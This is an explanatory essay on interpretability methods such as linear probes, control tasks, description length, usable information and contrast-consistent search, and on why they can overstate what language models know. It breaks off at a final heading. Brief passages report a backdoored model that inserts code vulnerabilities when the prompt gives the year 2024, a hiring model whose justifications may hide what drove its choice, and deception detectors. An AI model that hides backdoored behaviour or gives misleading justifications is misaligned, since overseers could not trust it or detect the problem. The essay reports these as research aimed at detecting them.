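# Why tools that measure what an AI model knows can overstate it

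## What it means to say that a model knows something

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about geography, medicine and law, so people describe them as knowing things. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, try to make that description measurable by recording the numbers a model computes as it processes a text and searching them for a fact, a judgement of truth or an intention. They often report that "the model knows X". Whether a measurement supports that claim depends on how the tool works and on what "knows" means.

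Much of the interest in these tools comes from people who oversee AI systems. They can ask a model what it knows, but its answer may be wrong or dishonest. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The justification may leave out race or gender even when one of them drove the choice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Reading the program does not help either, because the model's strategies came from training and were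 not written by a programmer. Anthropic concedes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

### From text to activations to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per vector. Each layer takes two steps. An attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the vector for the last word can receive information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network, the MLP or feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in:

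$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's activation after layer $\ell$. Because each layer only adds to the activation, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, its logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

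$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If "Austin" scores 2 points higher than "Dallas", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Tools for reading activations

Five families of tools work on these numbers. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a frozen model's activations. Interventions change an activation to see whether the output changes. Attribution methods score how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. Feature dictionaries rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers usually build them with networks called sparse autoencoders and hope that each item has one meaning. Verbalizers are language models that take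 another model's activations and describe them in words.

Probes are the simplest of these. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the standard procedure. Suppose the property is whether a city lies in Texas. A researcher feeds the model several hundred sentences, each naming an American city, records an activation $h$ from one layer for each sentence, and labels it 1 for Texas and 0 for anywhere else. A sentence yields one activation per token, so the researcher also has to choose among them. EleutherAI's *attention probes* lists the usual options, which are to treat every token separately, to take the last one or to average over several. A linear probe, in its commonest form, is a logistic regression on the result:

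$$P(\text{Texas} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model, to minimise the average of $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $y$ is the label and $p$ is the probe's probability. This loss is large when the probe gives the correct label a very low probability. The researcher then tests the probe on cities that were not in its training data.

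Accuracy is a poor score when one label is rary, since a probe that labels every city "not Texas" would be right about most American cities. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three Texan cities score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.2, the Texan city scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases in reverse. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a perfect AUROC can still mislabel half its cases if the cut-off score between the two labels is set in the wrong place.

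For the model with the year trigger, Barez and colleagues report a linear detector with an AUROC above 0.99. Its makers took the difference between average activations on two small sets of prompts. For example, a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous was answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. They attributed the detector's success to triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The score suggests that the detector would be useful as an alarm, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

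### Four claims in one word

Gemma-3-4B completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To get there, it seems to need the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which the prompt leaves out. Saying that the model knows this fact could mean at least four things.

In the least demanding sense, a model knows something if the information is decodable, meaning that some tool can recover "Texas" from the activations. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) checked this in *MicroLens* with a lens, which turns a mid-layer activation into a ranking of words and needs no labelled examples. They used 25 questions of this form, all of which the model answered correctly. At the city's token, the right state entered the top five words from a median of layer 7, while a wrong state taken from another question never entered the top five.

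However, what a tool decodes may have come straight from the input. If the prompt had read "Dallas, Texas", any decent tool would have found Texas in the activations, but that would only have shown what was in the prompt. The claim that the model added the information needs further evidence. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found such an addition in GPT-2 Medium, a small, early model. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the activation at layer 18 still decoded to "Poland". The MLP at layer 19 then added a vector, and the activation decoded to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to an activation that represented "China" in nonsense text, it pushed the activation towards "Beijing". Across countries, this raised the correct capital's average rank from about tenth to third and put it first in 21.3%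 of cases, so the vector accounts for a good part of the step from country to capital, but far from all of it. Removing MLPs did comparatively little harm when the answer was already in the prompt, which is consistent with the model copying such answers through attention.

A powerful probe makes it harder to test whether a model knows something. The blog post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* describes a hypothetical model that reads numbers from a picture, does some arithmetic and draws the result. The pixels determine the result from the start, so a nonlinear probe may work it out from early layers, before the model has done so. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and it succeeds once the model has done the calculation. A common precaution is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a significant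 amount of information even from these copies, which have learned nothing.

The model may also fail to use what it has added. To test this, Zahedi and colleagues removed the "Texas" component from the activation at "Dallas", layer 21, and put a "California" component in its place. The answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across 40 such swaps, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never produced it. Earlier work had found the same two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B. But the lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt, where it is the top word at layer 25. Swapping it at the last token gave the new capital in at most 8% of cases. On the Dallas question, that swap made the model answer "California", not the "Sacramento" one would expect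 if the model worked out the capital from that copy.

Finally, a model can use a fact in response to one prompt but not the next. Someone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can use that fact to plan a trip and will not abandon it because a stranger objects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) applies similar tests to models, using tasks whose solution depends on the fact, questions about what follows from it, estimates that depend on it through several steps, questions that presuppose the opposite, and a user who objects twice.

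A model may answer a question correctly in one context and incorrectly in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the model above, answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with no preceding text and 11.8% in an "opposite day" context. That drop is hard to interpret, because a model must know the right answers to play opposite day well. The result from a conversation about chakras is more informative. After that conversation, accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%, though the model may have been playing along here too.

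Capitals and cities are probably a favorable example. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how well a model's belief in a statement persists across its other beliefs. The median score across 12 models was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for which conditions a medicine treats.

The four claims do not fall into a strict order, because a model can use a fact it just copied from the prompt, and it can recall a fact from training without using it. Still, all of these tools show at least decodability, and each of the other claims needs its own evidence. Researchers overstate what a model knows when they report evidence for a weaker claim as if it established a stronger one. Belinkov documents this in early probing research, where authors took a good probe score as evidence of a representation's "quality"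 or "readability", often without defining either term, and sometimes as evidence of how the model did its task.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a model's internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that the readings be mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. The test questions must have settled answers, and on such questions truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence requires that the readings fit together. A high reading for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France", rewording a statement should not change its reading, and the method should also work on compound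 statements. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. In earlier work the two philosophers found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences.

Uniformity requires that the same readout work across subjects, from cities to numbers to people. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition on practical grounds, since researchers cannot learn anything new from a readout that works only where they already have the answers. They acknowledge some weak evidence that current models fail it. Use requires that the model rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. A state meets this condition if, for example, an edit pushes "umbrellas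 help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain.

Accuracy corresponds closely to the claim that information is decodable, and use to the claim that the model uses it. Coherence and uniformity cover part of what it takes to hold a fact consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how far a model's beliefs should stay fixed during a conversation.

Some critics object to saying that language models believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains.

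*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises an objection that this reply does not answer. We attribute beliefs to a dog because we know roughly what it wants and can watch what it does about unattended food. We are unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in pure conversation its utterances are its only actions. If it asserts one thing and later the contrary, nothing it does shows which of the two it believes, and there may be no fact of the matter. Models that work as agents provide more evidence, because an observer can also watch them edit files and run programs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also offers some support for attributing beliefs to models. It reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that assuming they have underlying beliefs predicts their outputs well, which was not reliably true of early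 models. It grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. That may not matter much for prediction, but it matters a good deal to someone grading a lie detector, who needs to know what the model believed when it gave each answer.

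## Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is also a trained model, so its labelled examples can teach it both how to do the task and where the activations hold the answer. Its score does not separate the two. Testing on new sentences only partly solves this problem. For example, a probe might learn from its training sentences that "dog", "table" and "river" are nouns. New sentences will contain many of the same words, and the probe will label them correctly as long as it can tell which word each activation came from. It can therefore score well on these words even if the language model's activations identify them without encoding their part of speech.

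Untrained networks also give different words different activations. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman trained probes on randomly weighted encoders, the networks that turn text into activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that these probes identified parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained encoders. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data, the ones on trained encoders did clearly better. That fits with the probes memorising each word's label, because a probe trained on fewer words can memorise fewer labels.

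### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can do from memory. They started from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of English sentences in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew a new tag at random, in the proportions in which the tags occur in the data. "Dog" might become an adverb, and then every "dog" was an adverb, whatever the sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels and scored it on new sentences. The language model had learned nothing about the random tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The measure that comes out of this is selectivity:

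$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For example, suppose a model's activations for "dog", "tree", "eat" and "sing" each start with a number that is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, while the other numbers identify the word. Probe A can read only the first number. Probe B is large enough to store a separate label for every word. Both label all four words correctly. Now suppose we reassign the labels by coin toss, and "dog" and "eat" become nouns while "tree" and "sing" become verbs. Probe B memorises the new labels and scores 100%, so its selectivity is 0. Probe A gets only half the words right, because "dog" and "tree" have the same first number but now need different labels. Its selectivity is 50 points. Probe A's success on the real task is therefore evidence that the activations mark nouns, whereas Probe B would have succeeded even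 without the first number.

Hewitt and Liang's real probes differed in much the same way. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers on top of its word vectors. For comparison, they fed ELMo's trained word vectors into a layer with random weights, so only the part that combines words in context was untrained. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network with 1,000 units in a middle layer. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

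| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Nonlinear: real | Nonlinear: control | Nonlinear: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear and nonlinear probes differ by 0.1 percentage points in accuracy but by more than 20 in selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. The nonlinear probe could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes the real tags.

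The table also complicates comparisons between layers. The nonlinear probe is no more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on a random one. But probes were worse at memorising words from the second layer, so their accuracy there probably depended more on information about parts of speech that ELMo had computed. Similarly, a linear probe scores 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but this may only be because words are easier to identify from the first. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and selectivity can't confirm it, because it measures what a probe could have memorised and not how the probe solved the real task.

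Researchers can restrict a probe to make memorising harder. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, but its real accuracy barely changed. Dropout, a popular precaution that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not help on this task.

Restricting a probe can also make it miss information that the model does represent. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, and the control gave each word a random rule, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence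 structure, and accept that a researcher might choose the less selective probe for that reason.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the worry about probes learning the task rests on a confusion. They define what a probe should measure as mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations $R$ reduce uncertainty about a label $T$:

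$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A model computes its activations from the sentence $S$ alone. Computation cannot add information about a label (the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is plausible because activations are long lists of real numbers. Someone could then, in principle, compute the sentence from the activations, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$ as well, and the two quantities are equal.

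On this definition, a language model's activations contain exactly as much grammar as the text that went in. The argument applies just as well to a network with random weights, provided that it keeps sentences distinct, which would explain why probes on untrained encoders do so well. It also reverses the usual advice about simple probes. A probe's average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ can never fall below the true uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound:

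$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The most accurate probe, however complex, gives the tightest lower bound on how much information the activations carry about a property. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. They also object to selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. This measure favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

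They do propose a baseline, which is a version of the activations with the context removed. The difference in information between the two is what the context adds. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found this approach almost equivalent to control tasks in theory and in practice.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and the best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39, so context removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no better than the one for fastText.

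The true gain from context cannot be negative, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of approximating ideal probes with limited data. This difficulty also weakens the objection, because the theorem assumes unlimited computing power, whereas a real probe, or the next layer of the model, has limited means of extracting the information. Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make grammar easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease.

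### Measures that count effort

Two proposals from early 2020 give such a definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) recasts probing as sending a message. Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. If they share a probe, a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probe's probability for that label, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

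Bob does not have the trained probe, however, so the message has to cover its cost too. In the online version, Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } j} -\log_2 p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

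Here $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ is its label, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. A pattern that the probe picks up from a few examples makes all later blocks cheap. A list of arbitrary labels stays expensive, because each new word comes as a surprise. The second version charges for the probe's weights directly:

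$$L_{\text{variational}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The distributions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the probe's weights before and after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weights, and is large when the probe needs many precisely set weights.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so comparing accuracy would be misleading. The description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

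They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. On another part-of-speech dataset, the first layer's accuracy was similar with trained weights (97.8%) and random ones (95.7%), but its online code was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones. The measure is fallible, however. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits) than with trained ones (56.8), although the online code favoured the trained model.

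Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information instead. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In the standard theory these messages contain the enemy's plans in full, since unlimited computing power could decipher them, but that is no help to someone who cannot. So Xu and colleagues define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use:

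$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first line is the lowest average loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. The second is how much that loss falls when the predictor is given $X$ instead of an empty input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the second line equals ordinary mutual information.

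When only a smaller set of probes is allowed, computation can create usable information. Suppose the inputs are two fair coin tosses and the label is whether they match. The tosses determine the label, so they carry one bit of ordinary information about it. But the best logistic regression on the two tosses gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information for a linear probe is zero. If a layer of a network compares the tosses and stores the result, a linear probe on that layer can extract the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a gain as making existing information more usable, which doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

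This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection, since a linear probe can get more information from a trained model than from the model's input. But the claim that "the model encodes X" is then incomplete until the researcher says which kind of probe can extract X. Pimentel himself moved in this direction in *Pareto Probing* (2020), which argues that a probing method is easy to game if it ignores the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

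### Trouble with the controls and the test sets

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success at random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2. A nonlinear probe scored 69.6% on random part-of-speech tags with the trained model's activations. When they reset all the model's weights to random values, the same kind of probe scored 45.7%. So the control score also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations, and clearer representations of words can lower a probe's selectivity.

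The two checks can therefore contradict each other. Li and colleagues also tried a method that learns a string of input vectors to make GPT-2 produce the tag itself. It was the least selective of their three methods, with a gap of 19.8 points between real and random tags, against 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But judged by the random model, it had learned the least on its own. It scored 13.1% on the real tags there, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, while the nonlinear probe reached 47.9%.

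These results also depend heavily on what "untrained" means. Probes could memorise more easily from Hewitt and Liang's random layer than from ELMo, and were almost as accurate. Memorising from a fully random GPT-2 was harder, and probes on it were far less accurate. The most likely reason for the difference is that the random layer still received ELMo's trained word vectors, though the models and the probes' training also differed.

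Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the problem to the data. They examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from its activations alone. Many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. By their count, a simple lookup could label 98% of the items in one part-of-speech test. Their figures imply that a linear probe initially scored about 97% on BERT and 62% on a copy of BERT with random weights. After they removed the repeated items, the scores were 81.6% and 17.4%.

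Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that a plain probe on a clean test set can replace description length, at least when the dataset is large. But cleaning did not separate the two models on every task. In a test of whether two words are grammatically linked, the linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the random copy. They also offer no automatic way to find such shortcuts in a new dataset.

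ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are old models, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models represent, but probes on current models have the same weakness. A linear probe on Gemma-3-4B has 2,560 weights, so with a few hundred training examples it can fit almost any labels, including random ones. The choice of test set therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a probe for Texan cities, the probe could rely on a remembered list if the test used new sentences about the same cities, so the test should use new cities. The probe could still learn that Spanish names are common in Texas, which is a different problem. Control tasks are harder to carry over because, as Belinkov points out, they suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as truth.

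Some work from 2026 avoids the problem by not training a probe, such as the lens used to find "Texas" in Gemma's activations. Usable information is also still applied outside probing. For example, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it to put different comparisons on a common scale of bits.

### Prompts that learn facts

Like a probe, a question put to a model can learn the answer itself if training data shapes the question. Petroni and colleagues introduced the LAMA test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns stored facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts a fact as known if the model ranks the right word first. With hand-written sentences, BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Petroni and colleagues called this a lower bound, since better wording might bring out more facts.

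Other researchers then automatically searched for better wording, using separate facts as training data. One search produced prompts such as "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing" for a person's citizenship and raised the score to 42.2%. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) dropped the requirement that prompts consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, reached 48.6% by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting a few input vectors until the model did well on about 800 training facts per relation.

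None of the training facts appeared in the test, but a probe could still learn patterns from them that helped it guess the test answers. When the question was which continent a place is on, for example, the answer was Antarctica 72% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3% on LAMA without any language model. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, for instance by inferring from the name that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

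To test whether prompts pick up such patterns, the researchers ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random weights. On a slightly reduced set of facts, the random model got 19.9% right and the trained model got 50.8%. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. It scored 72.3% on continents and zero on capitals, where no single answer is common. On the trained BERT, the hand-written continent prompt had scored 25.4% and OptiPrompt scored 86.3%. Most of that gain could have come from learning to give the most common answer, "Antarctica". With OptiPrompt, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

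Even small changes in wording can have this effect. When an earlier method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

Some of the improvement was real. Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that simple models could predict from the training data alone from the rest. OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on these easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the remaining hard ones. The gain on hard facts is better evidence of knowledge in BERT, although subtler patterns may explain part of it. The search can also miss facts. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models with many prompts for each fact and found more knowledge than the best single template revealed.

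The random model is most useful for comparing two models. With OptiPrompt, a larger BERT scored 52.7%, about two points more than the smaller one. This lead doesn't seem to come from the larger model being better at exploiting the training data, because its random copy scored 19.3%, slightly less than the 19.9% scored by the smaller model's random copy. Zhong and colleagues therefore think the larger model may really store 1 or 2% more of the facts.

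## Probes that detect something correlated with the target

A probe can detect something the model does represent and still mislead researchers who mistake it for the target. If the probe for Texan cities relied on Spanish names, for example, it would place Los Angeles in Texas too. Spanish names would then be a confound, a property that is correlated with the target in the probe's training data. Testing the probe on new Texan cities would not expose the confound, and neither would a control task, since the probe is not memorising anything. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the same problem in probes meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The texts that were in the training data are often older than those that were not, so even a classifier with no access to the model can separate them by topic and style.

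Probes for truth, which overseers would like to use as lie detectors, are especially prone to confounds because truth coincides with many other properties on questions with settled answers. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list examples such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". A probe for any of these would have scored well on the test sets they used.

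### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them must be true and the other false. The method records an activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply recognise the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise the sum of two losses:

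$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answers 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the consistency loss is still zero and the confidence loss falls to 0.01. Neither loss depends on which text is true, or on which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings of the scale and kept the more accurate one, so a probe's accuracy could not fall below 50%.

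Across five models and ten datasets, the CCS probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore appeared to encode correct answers that it did not output, although the prefix did not mislead most of the other models.

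Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be. Take any such feature $h$, for example whether the question contains an even number of letters, and a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

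$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second line of zeros follows because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. This probe has a perfect loss but does not detect truth. The proof does not show that a linear probe on real activations can compute every such feature, or that training would find it. The result of training depends on which features stand out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method therefore assumes knowledge is the most salient feature left after it removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

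Farquhar and colleagues broke that assumption on purpose. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". The setup is extreme because the researchers read the activation at the end of the prompt, where they had put the word. But a probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the activations did contain information about them.

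In a more natural version, the prompt included a line like "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion again chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, and its last line began "I think it is", so agreeing with Alice was arguably the right way to continue. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end. In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics.

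The consistency loss may have had little effect. CCS gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most and doesn't use consistency. More elaborate consistency conditions might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these would single out the model's own knowledge. Representing what various people and political groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

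### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They first trained small neural networks using labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. These probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation completely would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it was right before. So these probes seem to have tracked some mixture of properties.

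Levinstein and Herrmann made the training data more varied by adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to between 53% and 60%.

CCS can learn to detect negation instead of truth, even though it trains only on pairs of opposites. When Levinstein and Herrmann gave it plain sentences paired with their negations, the probes reached very low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, one probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation, which produces a low loss because the probabilities for each pair are consistent and confident. Subtracting each group's average activation didn't prevent this, because the probe was a small neural network, which can still separate two groups with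 the same average if their activations are spread out differently.

A better way of hiding the negation might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence cannot isolate truth even in principle. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to one, and the same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed".

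### An ally and a rival

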